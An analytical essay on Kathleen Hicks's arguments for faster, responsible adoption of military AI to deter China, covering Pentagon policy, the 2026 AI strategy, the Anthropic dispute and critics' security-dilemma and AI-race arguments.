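# Kathleen Hicks on AI and US–China Military Competition

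## What Hicks argued in her speeches from 2021 to 2024

Kathleen Hicks was the United States Deputy Secretary of Defense, the second-ranking civilian in the Pentagon, from 2021 to 2025. In speeches in office, she argued that the American armed forces had to adopt artificial intelligence and other new technology faster to deter China from starting a war, and that they could do so responsibly. She had spent most of her career in defense planning. In her May 2023 speech, *Keynote Address at the Ash Carter Exchange on Innovation and National Security*, she recalled working in the 1990s as a Presidential Management Intern on the staff of Ash Carter, later Secretary of Defense, and helping him shift military effort toward the Indo-Pacific under President Obama. She also worked at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

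A Deputy Secretary runs the department from day to day and shapes its budget, and can overrule people within it. The Army, Navy and Air Force run their own weapons programs, and Congress supplies the money. In a session with reporters (Defense Writers Group, 2023), the moderator relayed a remark by Robert Gates, a former Secretary of Defense, that everyone in the department can say no but only the Secretary and the Deputy can say yes. Hicks answered that she and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, could look across a stalled program and order a barrier removed. She had no such power over Congress. She was then working under her ninth continuing resolution, a stopgap law that largely freezes spending at the previous year's level, and she estimated that the Pentagon had lost about four years of modernization in eleven to such laws.

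The Pentagon calls China its pacing challenge, meaning the rival it measures its own forces against. In the May 2023 speech, Hicks distinguished China from Russia, which she called an acute threat, and from regional threats such as Iran and North Korea. Only China, she said, had "the will and increasingly the capability to remake the international order". She argued for deterrence, mostly deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail. In her argument, AI contributes to this deterrence largely through decision advantage, the ability to understand a situation and act on it faster and better than an opponent.

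When Hicks spoke of safety, she meant that the equipment soldiers use works reliably. In this debate, "AI safety" can also mean preventing a catastrophe from advanced AI that escapes human control.

### Trust and data, 2021

Hicks gave an early version of the argument on June 22, 2021, at the Pentagon's AI symposium, hosted by the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the military's central AI office. JAIC's *2021 DoD AI Symposium* (2021) quoted her warning that China "views AI as a way to surpass our military". The remedies she proposed focused on the Pentagon itself.

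Hicks argued that integrating AI is about trust, and that a responsible AI ecosystem is the foundation of that trust. This general claim survives only in a reporter's paraphrase, in the Department of Defense's *Hicks Announces New Artificial Intelligence Initiative*. Popular Science's *The Department of Defense wants to use more AI* quotes her as saying that operators "must trust the outcomes of AI systems". She also said that commanders must trust the technology's legal, ethical and moral foundations, and that the public must trust the values the Pentagon builds into it. On this view, responsibility is a condition of adoption, because a commander who doubts a planning tool won't use it, however good it is.

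Hicks's other remedy was to make data easier to share. In her memorandum of May 5, 2021, *Creating Data Advantage*, she had told leaders to make all the Department of Defense's data visible, accessible, understandable, linked, trustworthy, interoperable and secure. She backed this with five "data decrees", which are reproduced in the Naval Postgraduate School's *U.S. DoD Data Decrees*. Under the first, all Pentagon data is "an enterprise resource", so an office that collects data may not treat it as private property. The second requires offices to list their data in a shared catalog, with common interface specifications, so that other people's software can find and read it. Machine learning needs large stocks of usable examples, and nobody can assemble them if each branch keeps its records to itself.

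At the symposium Hicks announced the AI and Data Acceleration initiative (ADA), which she named after the computing pioneer Ada Lovelace, to apply this in the field. It would send data teams to all eleven combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a particular region or for a particular function. The teams would catalog and automate the flow of data, and stay until the command could manage without them. "Flyaway" teams of technical experts would help the commands automate their work with AI. The Pentagon would use what the teams learned to update its networks and remove policy barriers, and would also build common data platforms. Hicks wanted each exercise to build on the one before, as software engineers release a product and then revise it. She conceded that military AI "has often appeared to be more rhetoric than action".

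In January 2024 the Defense Innovation Board (2024), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, found that the data decrees had "proven difficult to operationalize and scale" because the department had implemented them without focus. Access to data was still the central obstacle. The finding supports Hicks's view of what the problem was, but it counts against the idea that an order from the Deputy's office could fix it.

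### The Ash Carter Exchange, May 2023

Hicks made the argument most fully in her speech of May 9, 2023, which has an official transcript. She began with the Second World War, when American industry outproduced the Axis powers, and then turned to the Cold War. When the Soviet Union massed tanks and troops in Europe, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA responded with Assault Breaker, a program that combined sensors, lasers and microelectronics so that American forces could strike with precision. Her later remarks about China follow the Cold War example, in which the rival has greater numbers and the United States responds with something new. The Second World War example fits less well, because the United States won that war with greater numbers.

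She then said the Pentagon's measure of success was whether China's leaders wake up every day, consider the risks of aggression and conclude that "today is not the day". She wanted that to remain true through 2027, 2035 and 2049, which Beijing treats as milestones for its armed forces, and beyond. This measure can only detect failure, because a day without an attack doesn't show whether American forces deterred Beijing or Beijing had no intention of attacking.

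Hicks argued that the obstacles were mostly inside the Pentagon. She said the department's money and legal powers had "not yet" produced the results it needed. She blamed risk aversion, workforce gaps, slow investment processes, late appropriations, and a habit of counting platforms and personnel instead of asking what they could do. She suggested that the problem "may be 'innovation adoption,' rather than 'innovation' itself". The supply of ideas had outgrown demand, she said, partly because bureaucrats, and sometimes Congress, resisted cutting investment in older systems.

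Hicks wanted the Pentagon to put good ideas into production faster while still rejecting bad ones. People in defense procurement usually deplore the gap between a working prototype and a production line, which they call the "valley of death". Hicks said there should be one, "and probably more than one", because many ideas are bad.

She reported progress in four areas, starting with AI. She tied it to Joint All-Domain Command and Control, an effort to connect sensors and forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace so that commanders can act quickly. She discussed responsible AI separately, as part of attracting new partners, and said that norms of responsible behavior set the United States apart from its international competitors. In 2021 she had presented the same policies as a way to win the confidence of Pentagon personnel and the public.

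Hicks also said that innovation is a critical tool "but it is not a strategy itself". She argued that the country should respond "with confidence and urgency, not react with pessimism and panic", and that competition does not mean conflict. On this view, speed has value only where it serves a plan for a particular military problem. A panicked department would probably buy things that do not help.

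Three years later Hicks returned to the adoption problem with Aaron Sherman, her former speechwriter. In *Move Fast and Scale*, they describe a trip to California in April 2022 on which young Space Force officers and companies repeated complaints she had already heard and that remained unaddressed. By then a department-wide group had begun a search that identified more than 40 barriers to innovation. Hicks and Sherman also cite earlier cases. Gates had struggled to persuade Air Force leaders that drones belonged in their future, and the Navy's plan for a carrier-based surveillance and strike drone shrank into a refueling tanker, though they allow that the Navy's choice may have been wise. Hicks and Sherman are defending their own program, but these cases predate it and suggest that getting a service to want a system is a separate problem from inventing it.

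### Mass, and the argument as premises

On August 28, 2023, in a speech entitled "The Urgency to Innovate", Hicks said new technology had to overcome China's advantage, which was "mass. More ships. More missiles. More people", as quoted in *Innovation Key to U.S. Defense in Competition with the PRC*, an editorial from VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. She proposed to do this through Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Attritable systems, such as some drones and self-piloting boats, are cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon to produce thousands of autonomous weapon systems to counter China* (2023) mistakenly presented "more ships" and "more missiles" as the American plan, though Hicks's plan also relied on large numbers, in this case of autonomous systems.

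Hicks said the American advantage was ingenuity, which China could never "blunt, steal, or copy". She repeated the line on September 6 at the Defense News Conference, explaining that ingenuity is "embedded in our people". According to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023), she described the systems she had in mind as "small, smart, cheap, and many". They could "help a determined defender stop a larger aggressor from achieving its objectives", which is deterrence by denial. She promised a "game-changing shift", a phrase quoted in the headline of The Hill's *Pentagon’s new AI drone initiative seeks ‘game-changing shift’ to global defense*, and said that the initiative was as much about changing the Pentagon's culture as its technology.

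By then all the parts of the argument were in place. Hicks never set them out as a list, but they fit together like this:

1. China has the will, and increasingly the means, to remake the international order.
2. China's greatest military advantage is mass.
3. America's greatest advantage is innovation, which China cannot copy.
4. What holds the United States back is slow adoption of innovations more than any shortage of them.
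5. If the Pentagon adopts them faster, China's leaders will conclude each day that "today is not the day".

The third and fourth premises are in tension. If adoption is the bottleneck, a rival that invents less but fields new technology faster could gain the military advantage. Hicks would presumably reply that ingenuity makes faster adoption worthwhile. That is reasonable, but it means the American advantage depends on reforms that the Pentagon had so far failed to carry out.

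New weapons deter an attacker only if the attacker knows or at least suspects that they exist, and believes that they would work. Yet Hicks told the Defense Writers Group that she would not necessarily announce which systems Replicator had chosen, because its operational goal was "to create dilemmas for China" and for any other competitor that might try to undermine it. Secrecy can deter, since a military planner who does not know which weapons an attack would face must prepare for more possibilities. But it also gives Beijing less proof that an attack would fail.

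### Decision advantage and language models, November 2023

On November 2, 2023, Hicks presented a strategy for the data and software behind the machines that Replicator would field. It replaced the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy and 2020 data strategy. The Department of Defense's *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy* (2023) quotes her as saying that the main reason for bringing AI into operations was that "it improves our decision advantage". She said AI could make commanders' decisions faster and more accurate, which "can be decisive in deterring a fight and winning in a fight". AI would thus serve deterrence both by adding autonomous systems and by getting more out of the forces that the United States already had.

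The strategy sets five aims:

- better awareness of the battlespace
- adaptive planning of forces
- fast, precise and resilient "kill chains" (the steps from finding a target to striking it)
- resilient supply
- efficient business operations

The strategy's "hierarchy of needs" is a pyramid with good data at the base, analytics in the middle and responsible AI at the top. Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the strategy deliberately omitted a short list of winning applications because the winners might change. According to Breaking Defense's *DoD releases new AI adoption strategy building on industry advancements* (2023), he explained that the JAIC set out in 2018 to build one central system for developing machine-learning models because industry did not yet sell one. He said that by 2022 every major vendor did, so the Pentagon would let each component choose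 its own, provided it followed common rules on matters such as monitoring models and labeling data.

At the same briefing, Hicks told reporters that most commercial systems based on large language models "aren't yet technically mature enough to comply with our ethical AI ...", which require military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Pentagon had nevertheless found more than 180 cases where generative AI could help under human oversight, such as debugging software and speeding up the analysis of battle damage, and she said that not all of them were notional. Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon had set up in August, was to work out how to adopt the tools responsibly.

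Hicks denied that this caution made the military weaker. "Unsafe systems are ineffective systems", she said that day. The following January she told an interviewer that safety and effectiveness "aren't trade-offs, they're one and the same", according to a transcript from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Her point is sound on reliability, since a model that invents facts will mislead a commander who relies on it. It is weaker on time. Waiting until a tool meets the principles takes months, even when waiting is right, and anyone arguing for urgency has to count that delay as a drawback. Hicks's practical answer was to go ahead with the uses that were ready and do more work on the rest.

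### Investors and allies, 2024

On January 30, 2024, Hicks spoke to people who fund and build technology at the American Dynamism Summit in Washington. She said the Pentagon had been the largest investor in technology through the 1970s, but private entrepreneurs now led, so the military had to get better at adopting what others invented. She also gave a political reason for thinking that America would do this well. "We don't seek to control innovation or make it toe the party line", she said, according to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Makes Case That Effective Defense Innovation Is Moving Forward* (2024), while China forced its technology companies to comply with political ideology. She again asked for "urgency and confidence".

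Hicks was partly making a sales pitch when she cited a request for $145 billion for research and development and $170 billion for procurement as a reason to invest in defense. Her interviewer, Sharon Weinberger of the Wall Street Journal, raised investors' complaint that about $100 billion of private money had gone into defense since 2021 and Pentagon purchases had not kept up. Hicks replied that there was plenty of procurement money, and the question was whether the Pentagon was buying what its forces needed. As evidence of progress, she cited nearly 200 programs, worth more than $35 billion, that had cut up to six years from delivery times. Six years is the maximum, so it gives little indication of how much time a typical program saved.

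Hicks drew on the war in Ukraine in a speech at the Royal United Services Institute, a defense think tank in London, on December 10, 2024. She said Russia's early struggles "should be deeply concerning for Beijing" because the Chinese military had far less experience of modern war and had not fought one in 40 years. She also qualified the case for new technology. Small drones in Ukraine were correcting artillery fire in real time, she said, so armies needed both "uncrewed systems, and 155mm artillery rounds" at scale. In the January interview with a16z, she had already called the Ukrainian record on autonomy "a more mixed picture" than that of commercial satellites.

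Hicks put more emphasis on allies in her London speech. She called alliances an "asymmetric advantage" and said that democracies' most enduring strengths come from their economies, cultures and ideas, which no military can "shape or own alone". The Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Future Character of Warfare in London Keynote Address* (2024) also quotes her on "America's current global lead in software and responsible AI". In 2021 she had presented AI as a way China hoped to overtake the American military, but by the end of 2024 she was describing it as a field in which the United States was ahead.

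Hicks also changed her argument for responsible AI. She first presented it as a way to get commanders and the public to trust the technology, and later as an advantage over China in its own right. Nextgov's *Pentagon official says US values will outcompete Beijing in AI* (2024) and the Department of Defense's *Hicks Highlights DOD's Commitment to Responsible AI Use* reported speeches in which she developed the later claim. Her view of the obstacle changed little. Olay's *Deputy Defense Secretary outlines plan tied to strategic competition with China* reported that one of the four lessons for competing with China in her farewell speech of January 10, 2025, was that delivery is paramount.

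## Whether American values are an advantage in military AI

Hicks developed her case for values in two speeches in 2024. On March 5, at a conference in Tampa, she said that in competition with China the advantage would always go to the country that uses AI "better, faster, smarter and safer". She said the United States was that country because it had better chips, talent, schools, technology and allies, and "values that guide how we use data and AI". Nextgov's reporter called the contest a "global AI arms race", though the article quotes Hicks as saying "strategic competition".

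She gave the other speech, *Remarks of Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen H. Hicks* (2024), on October 29 to a forum on responsible AI in defense. She said AI "will only be used and effective where it is trusted and trustworthy" and that American values "set us apart from our strategic competitors". She credited the Pentagon's policies with making its AI "more resilient and effective than ever", but gave no figures.

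Her case combines three ideas about how values might produce military strength:

- Open societies innovate more.
- Commanders and troops adopt systems they trust.
- Allies, companies and skilled people prefer a partner that declares limits on what it will do.

Each could be true without the others. An open society might produce the best models in the world while its officers leave them unused.

The idea about innovation has the least to do with Pentagon policy. American universities and companies were open long before the Pentagon wrote any principles for AI. Even if the United States leads China, the cause could be chips and talent, which Hicks also listed, rather than values. Inside Defense reported that in the March speech she also named the data the Pentagon had gathered over "decades of real-world, modern military operations", but that strength comes from having fought a lot and owes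 little to openness.

### The policies Hicks relied on

The Pentagon adopted its five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, during President Trump's first term, and Hicks reaffirmed them. Some are quite demanding. A "reliable" system must have explicit, well-defined uses, and the Pentagon must test it within those uses throughout its service. A "governable" system must allow people to switch it off if it behaves in ways they did not intend. In June 2022 the Pentagon released a plan for putting the principles into practice, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway.

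The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Hicks approved the current version in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not all aircraft of a given model.

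Most autonomous weapons need two rounds of senior approval. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve the weapon before formal development. In the second round, before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the under secretary for research. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended, that it has had a legal review, and that testing covers what an enemy might do to fool it.

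The directive exempts some weapons from this review, mainly those that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision. It doesn't apply at all to cyber weapons or mines. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, a power Hicks held until January 2025.

The directive "does not prohibit the development of any systems" and only adds a layer of scrutiny for some of them, according to Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the update. He said this in *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

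### What "a human responsible" means

Hicks often put the policy more simply than the directive does. "There is always a human responsible for the use of force, full stop", she said in September 2023 while promoting Replicator, according to The Hill, and she repeated the point in Tampa. The directive says a weapon's design must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

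Hicks's sentence is about who is responsible for an attack, and the directive's sentence is about what a weapon's design must allow. Neither requires a person to approve each strike. A commander could, for example, send an armed drone to patrol a stretch of sea for two hours and attack any landing craft of a certain type. The commander has judged the place, the time and the kind of target, and is responsible for the result, while the drone's software picks the individual boats. The directive classes this drone as an autonomous weapon, so senior officials would have to approve it twice before it entered service, but nobody would have to approve each attack after that.

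Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the update for leaving the phrase "appropriate levels" as ambiguous as it was in 2012. Some flexibility may be justified, because a ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles can't approve each interception, while an attack on a building leaves more time to think. But the directive does not specify which level suits which case, and a listener could easily take Hicks's "full stop" for a stricter rule than the one she signed.

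### Whether trust leads to adoption

Horowitz made the argument about trust in much the same terms as Hicks. "A weapon system that isn't safe, that isn't predictable, doesn't work", he told CSIS, and no commander would want to rely on one. This is plausible, but it depends on safeguards making a system more reliable and on that reliability making people use it.

The second step can fail if officers distrust a good tool, or if they rely too much on a bad one because it has passed an official review. To prevent over-reliance, the directive requires displays to make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and training to cover the system's limitations. These rules are sensible, but they aren't evidence that soldiers' trust matches what the machines can do. The Pentagon could test this by giving similar units the same tool with and without the safeguards, then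 comparing how often they used it and how often they were right to use it. Hicks and Horowitz argued from principle and cited no results of this kind.

The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that clear rules help adoption by removing confusion. According to Horowitz, some people inside the department thought the 2012 directive prohibited autonomous weapons, while people outside suspected the Pentagon of "building killer robots in the basement". The update left the core of the policy unchanged, as Garamone reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). It added a flowchart and a working group to advise on which weapons need review. Experts told Breaking Defense that these turned a vague process into a procedure people could follow. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, which often criticizes such weapons, thought the aim was "to give a green light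 to commanders and project managers".

This supports Hicks's view that responsibility and speed can go together. But the gain comes from officials knowing what they may build rather than from troops trusting a machine. The policy also looks less like a moral restraint, since the update helped by clarifying how much the Pentagon already allowed.

None of this evidence is about China. Even a perfect survey of American officers wouldn't show how much Chinese officers trust their own systems. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, also wants weapons that work, and a one-party state can test them thoroughly. Horowitz himself said that safe and predictable military AI was "in everybody's interest". If he is right, careful testing is good practice for any military, and it gives the United States an advantage only if the PLA does it worse. Hicks might answer that the PLA will,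 because officers in an authoritarian system hide bad news from their superiors. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but it can't be tested with American policy documents.

### Whether partners prefer declared limits

The main evidence that limits on military AI attract allies is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in The Hague in February 2023. States that endorse it accept norms including respect for international humanitarian law and appropriate testing. Horowitz counted 51 endorsers in January 2024, including the United States, and his interviewer noted that Russia and China were not among them. Hicks reported almost 60 endorsers in October 2024.

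The growing list shows that many governments were willing to accept the American norms, but not that any of them shared more data or bought more American equipment as a result. Horowitz's own account of work with Australia and Britain, which were close American allies long before the declaration, suggests that export licenses and the legal authority to cooperate matter more. The three countries were developing a common algorithm to process data from the sonar buoys that their patrol aircraft drop to find submarines, and he discussed both licensing and legal authority as obstacles. Congress had just passed a law to ease the licensing.

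The declaration is also in tension with the claim of advantage. American diplomats wanted China to sign it, and Horowitz hoped that every country would. If China signed and kept its word, the norms would no longer set the United States apart. That might well make the world safer, but Hicks would need another basis for claiming an American advantage.

Many governments want stricter limits on autonomous weapons than Washington offers. More than 120 countries have endorsed the goal of a treaty to prohibit and regulate these weapons and preserve "meaningful human control", according to the Kroc Institute, a center for peace studies at the University of Notre Dame. The United States is among a small group of powerful countries that oppose discussing one. A government risks little by endorsing the goal of a treaty, and some of these countries have no plans to buy such weapons. Still, if declared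 limits win the United States friends, stricter limits would probably win it more.

### The January 2026 strategy

A Deputy Secretary's successors can change her policies. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy for the Pentagon, which by then also used the name Department of War. The memorandum (Department of War, 2026) calls for an "AI-first" force and describes military AI as a race throughout. It also uses the phrase "AI arms race", which in coverage of Hicks's Tampa speech was a journalist's wording rather than hers.

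Hegseth kept more of Hicks's program than this tone suggests. He ordered every part of the department to comply with her data decrees, citing her May 2021 memorandum by name. Offices had 30 days to deliver their data catalogs to the Chief Digital and AI Office, and seven days to justify any refusal of its requests for data. These deadlines may improve implementation, which the Defense Innovation Board had criticized as poor. Hegseth also shared Hicks's view that private companies and data from past wars are American strengths. His list of "core asymmetric advantages" includes computing, model innovation, entrepreneurship, capital markets and combat data, but not values.

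Hegseth broke with her on safety and speed. In October 2024 Hicks had said of speed and responsibility that "we don't have the luxury of choosing one or the other". In the strategy, Hegseth chooses speed, telling the department that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". The newest commercial models are to reach troops within 30 days of public release. In 2023 Hicks had said most such models were not mature enough to meet the ethical principles. Models have improved greatly since then, so some of the difference may reflect better technology. But 30 days leaves little time to test a new model for each of its military uses.

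The strategy mentions neither the ethical principles nor Directive 3000.09, but it requires the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI policy into line with the new memorandum. A section on "Responsible AI", subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", redefines the term to require models free of ideological "tuning" and of usage policies that restrict lawful military applications. Within 180 days, every contract for AI services was to allow "any lawful use".

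Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy treats responsible AI and ethics as "blockers" to be eliminated. The memorandum's list of blockers is narrower, but it includes testing and certification. A new "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements not set by statute. The senior review of autonomous weapons is department policy, so the board might be able to waive it. The directive gives the power to waive that review to the Deputy Secretary.

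The strategy will also produce some evidence on trust, because Hegseth ordered the department to measure how much people use its AI systems and how the systems affect missions. If use rises quickly under the looser rules, it will count against the idea that people adopt AI only where strong safeguards have earned their confidence. Usage figures alone won't show whether people are right to trust the systems.

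### The dispute with Anthropic

The demand for "any lawful use" soon led to a conflict with Anthropic, which refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026 President Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and in March the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the company says this has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

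The Pentagon issued its two designations of Anthropic under different laws, and the courts have split over them. On August 27 a federal judge in San Francisco struck one down, as Weinger reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued on November 20 that the court would probably agree.

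Both sides made arguments about reliability that resemble Hicks's. Anthropic said AI was not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons. The Pentagon feared that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation. According to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the court majority in Washington accepted that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorized. A military has to trust its supplier as well as the software, and a supplier's limits on how the software is used can weaken that trust.

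The case shows that at least one leading AI company cares enough about limits to lose a large customer over them, but others may prefer a less demanding customer. It is also unclear whether Hicks's policies would have satisfied Anthropic. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons after senior review, while Anthropic refused to supply its models for them at all. Unlike the 2026 strategy, however, Hicks's policies did not require suppliers to give up their own restrictions.

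The attempt to punish Anthropic for its terms of use also complicates Hicks's claim about open societies, which contrasts American freedom with Chinese party control. Yet Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon in public, sue it and win one of its two cases, which is the sort of openness she had in mind. That openness brought the military no advantage in this case, because the Pentagon is removing Claude from its systems.

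### Rewriting the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Regular review makes sense for a technology that changes this fast, but it also means that allies and companies can count on the text for only about a year at a time. In a letter to the Pentagon that month, Senator Ruben Gallego asked about protections for civilians in the development and use of autonomous weapons. Gallego (2026) argued that American power depends on a network of trusted allies, and that protecting it takes deliberate policy.

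Limits written into law would be harder to reverse. The Senate's version of the 2027 defense bill would turn some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. It would also require human judgment without saying what that judgment involves, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The House Armed Services Committee's version would extend the directive to AI used in planning missions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That would include software that lists targets for people to approve, which the directive's 2023 text largely doesn't cover because such software is not itself a weapon.

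## What critics say race framing does to safety

Hicks believed the United States could compete with China in military AI and keep that AI safe. Her critics think the competition itself makes AI less safe. Some attacked her program directly. Others object to race framing in general, which means describing AI as a contest with China that the United States must win or lead. Both groups rely more on argument, theory and past accidents than on measurement.

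### Objections to Hicks's program

Replicator's deadline of 18 to 24 months raised fears of rushed software. Klare reported in *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (October 2023) that many analysts worried autonomous weapons could cause catastrophic accidents if the Pentagon fielded them before their software was ready. He quoted Brett Darcey, a vice president of the drone maker Shield AI, who thought it "dangerous" to design software for an aircraft that nobody had built yet.

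Darcey was talking about the collaborative combat aircraft, a high-performance drone meant to accompany crewed aircraft on risky missions. The Air Force expected to spend $5.4 billion developing it over four years, so it was not one of the "small, smart, cheap, and many" systems Hicks had described. Klare thought Replicator might speed it up anyway. Hicks had said the initiative would begin by accelerating existing programs, which does little to reduce the risk unless their software already works.

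Klare also reported fears that people would lose control of the fighting and that the weapons would attack civilians by mistake. He quoted Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who told the New York Times on August 27, "You're stepping over a moral line by outsourcing killing to machines". Hicks announced Replicator the next day, so Wareham was criticizing autonomous weapons in general.

Wareham thinks it is wrong for sensors to determine who dies, even if they never pick the wrong person, so better testing would not resolve the objection. Hicks's assurance that a human is always responsible for the use of force doesn't resolve it either, because a machine may still select the target. Someone who cares only about results might accept machine targeting if it killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do, but Wareham's objection depends on the view that how the decision is made also matters.

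William Hartung, a critic of the arms industry, attacked Hicks's Replicator speech in *Will the Pentagon's Techno-Fantasies Pave the Way for War with China?* He pointed out that she gave it at a conference of the industry's biggest trade group. He called Replicator "techno-war" and a sign of a military-industrial complex "for the digital age", and questioned whether the Pentagon and its suppliers could build cheap systems that worked.

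The choice of audience is weak evidence of whom the program served, since the Pentagon has to buy its weapons from someone. Cheap drones also compete for funding with the expensive ships and aircraft that large contractors sell, though they suit the newer companies whose investors Hicks courted in 2024. On techno-optimism, Hicks had said that innovation "is not a strategy itself", and she warned in her farewell speech that unlimited budgets don't automatically produce military strength.

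Hartung also wrote that Replicator's swarms could hit thousands of targets in China at short notice. Hicks had described them as a way to stop an aggressor. Some drones could do both, and a Chinese planner can't easily tell which use the Americans intend.

### The security dilemma

Political scientists call this problem a security dilemma. When one state arms to protect itself, it makes another less secure, and the other may arm in response. Robert Jervis gave the standard account in 1978. For example, the United States might build drones to defend Taiwan, and China might fear a first strike and build more of its own. Washington would then see the Chinese drones as proof that it had been right to worry. Both countries could end up less safe even if neither wanted a war.

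Arming can still be the right choice. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, cites the political scientist Charles Glaser's argument that making a rival less secure may strengthen deterrence. The harm comes from how the rival reacts. Hicks's case therefore holds if American drones add more to deterrence than the Chinese response takes away, but one can't tell from theory alone whether they do.

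Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, worries most about speed. If one side's machines react faster than people can, the other side may feel forced to let machines make decisions too. He compares this to stock markets, where automated trading has contributed to "flash crashes". Regulators responded by making exchanges halt trading when prices move too fast, but no regulator could impose a similar halt in a war.

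The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), where Scharre works, argued that even robust and secure military AI could threaten stability by speeding up combat. Two automated defenses could each work as designed and still turn a minor clash into a battle before anyone could intervene. Hicks's maxim that "unsafe systems are ineffective systems" doesn't cover this danger. Scharre thinks warfare on that scale is probably decades away, and he notes that armed forces have their own reasons to want control of their weapons.

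In her farewell speech on January 10, 2025, reported in Breaking Defense's *Words matter, and other advice for Trump's incoming team*, Hicks said that "the possibility of a security dilemma should inform PRC and US policy". She told her successors to pay attention to their actions and words, which "matter more than you think". Olay's *Hicks Outlines Plan Tied to Strategic Competition With China* reports that she also repeated that competition does not mean conflict and said the Pentagon should not "needlessly provoke Beijing into starting a war".

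This advice is good but hard to follow. Hicks gave it in a speech titled "Outpacing the PRC", in which she also responded to Xi Jinping's remark that the United States was trying to bait him into invading Taiwan. She said that if Beijing saw the Pentagon preparing for a conflict, that was "because we're concerned Beijing will instigate one". Chinese officials could give the same reason for their own preparations.

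Such misreadings do happen. Defense One's *Pentagon 'concerned China will instigate' avoidable conflict* (2025) reports that General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called his Chinese counterpart shortly before the 2020 election and again after the January 2021 Capitol riot. Milley later told senators that intelligence had led him to believe the Chinese were worried about an American attack. AI had no part in that scare, but faster weapons would leave less time for such calls.

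### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to show how a race could reduce safety. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

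Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose Team A has a capability of 0.9 and Team B has 0.6, both teams know this, and enmity is 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. B can beat that score by setting its own safety just below 0.5, which gives it an expected payoff of almost 0.5. B would get only 0.4 (half of 0.8) if it lost, so it cuts its safety and wins.

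A therefore can't afford so much caution. If it chooses 0.6 instead, it scores 0.3, and B must drop below 0.3 to win. That would give B a payoff of just under 0.3, while losing gives it exactly 0.3. B has nothing to gain by cutting further, so A wins, with a 40% chance of disaster. In general, when the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety equals the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1:

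| Capability gap | Enmity | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |

The last row gives Hicks some support, since a team takes the greatest risks when its lead is narrow and can be careful when its lead is wide. In her farewell speech, she said she wanted the United States to be "constantly pushing to grow our lead". But the model treats capabilities as fixed, so it doesn't show what happens when both sides spend heavily to widen or close the gap.

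The critics' case depends on race framing increasing enmity. If officials keep describing China's progress as an American defeat, they may come to see that progress as almost as bad as a disaster and accept more risk to prevent it. The model shows the effects of greater enmity, but it can't show that speeches increase enmity.

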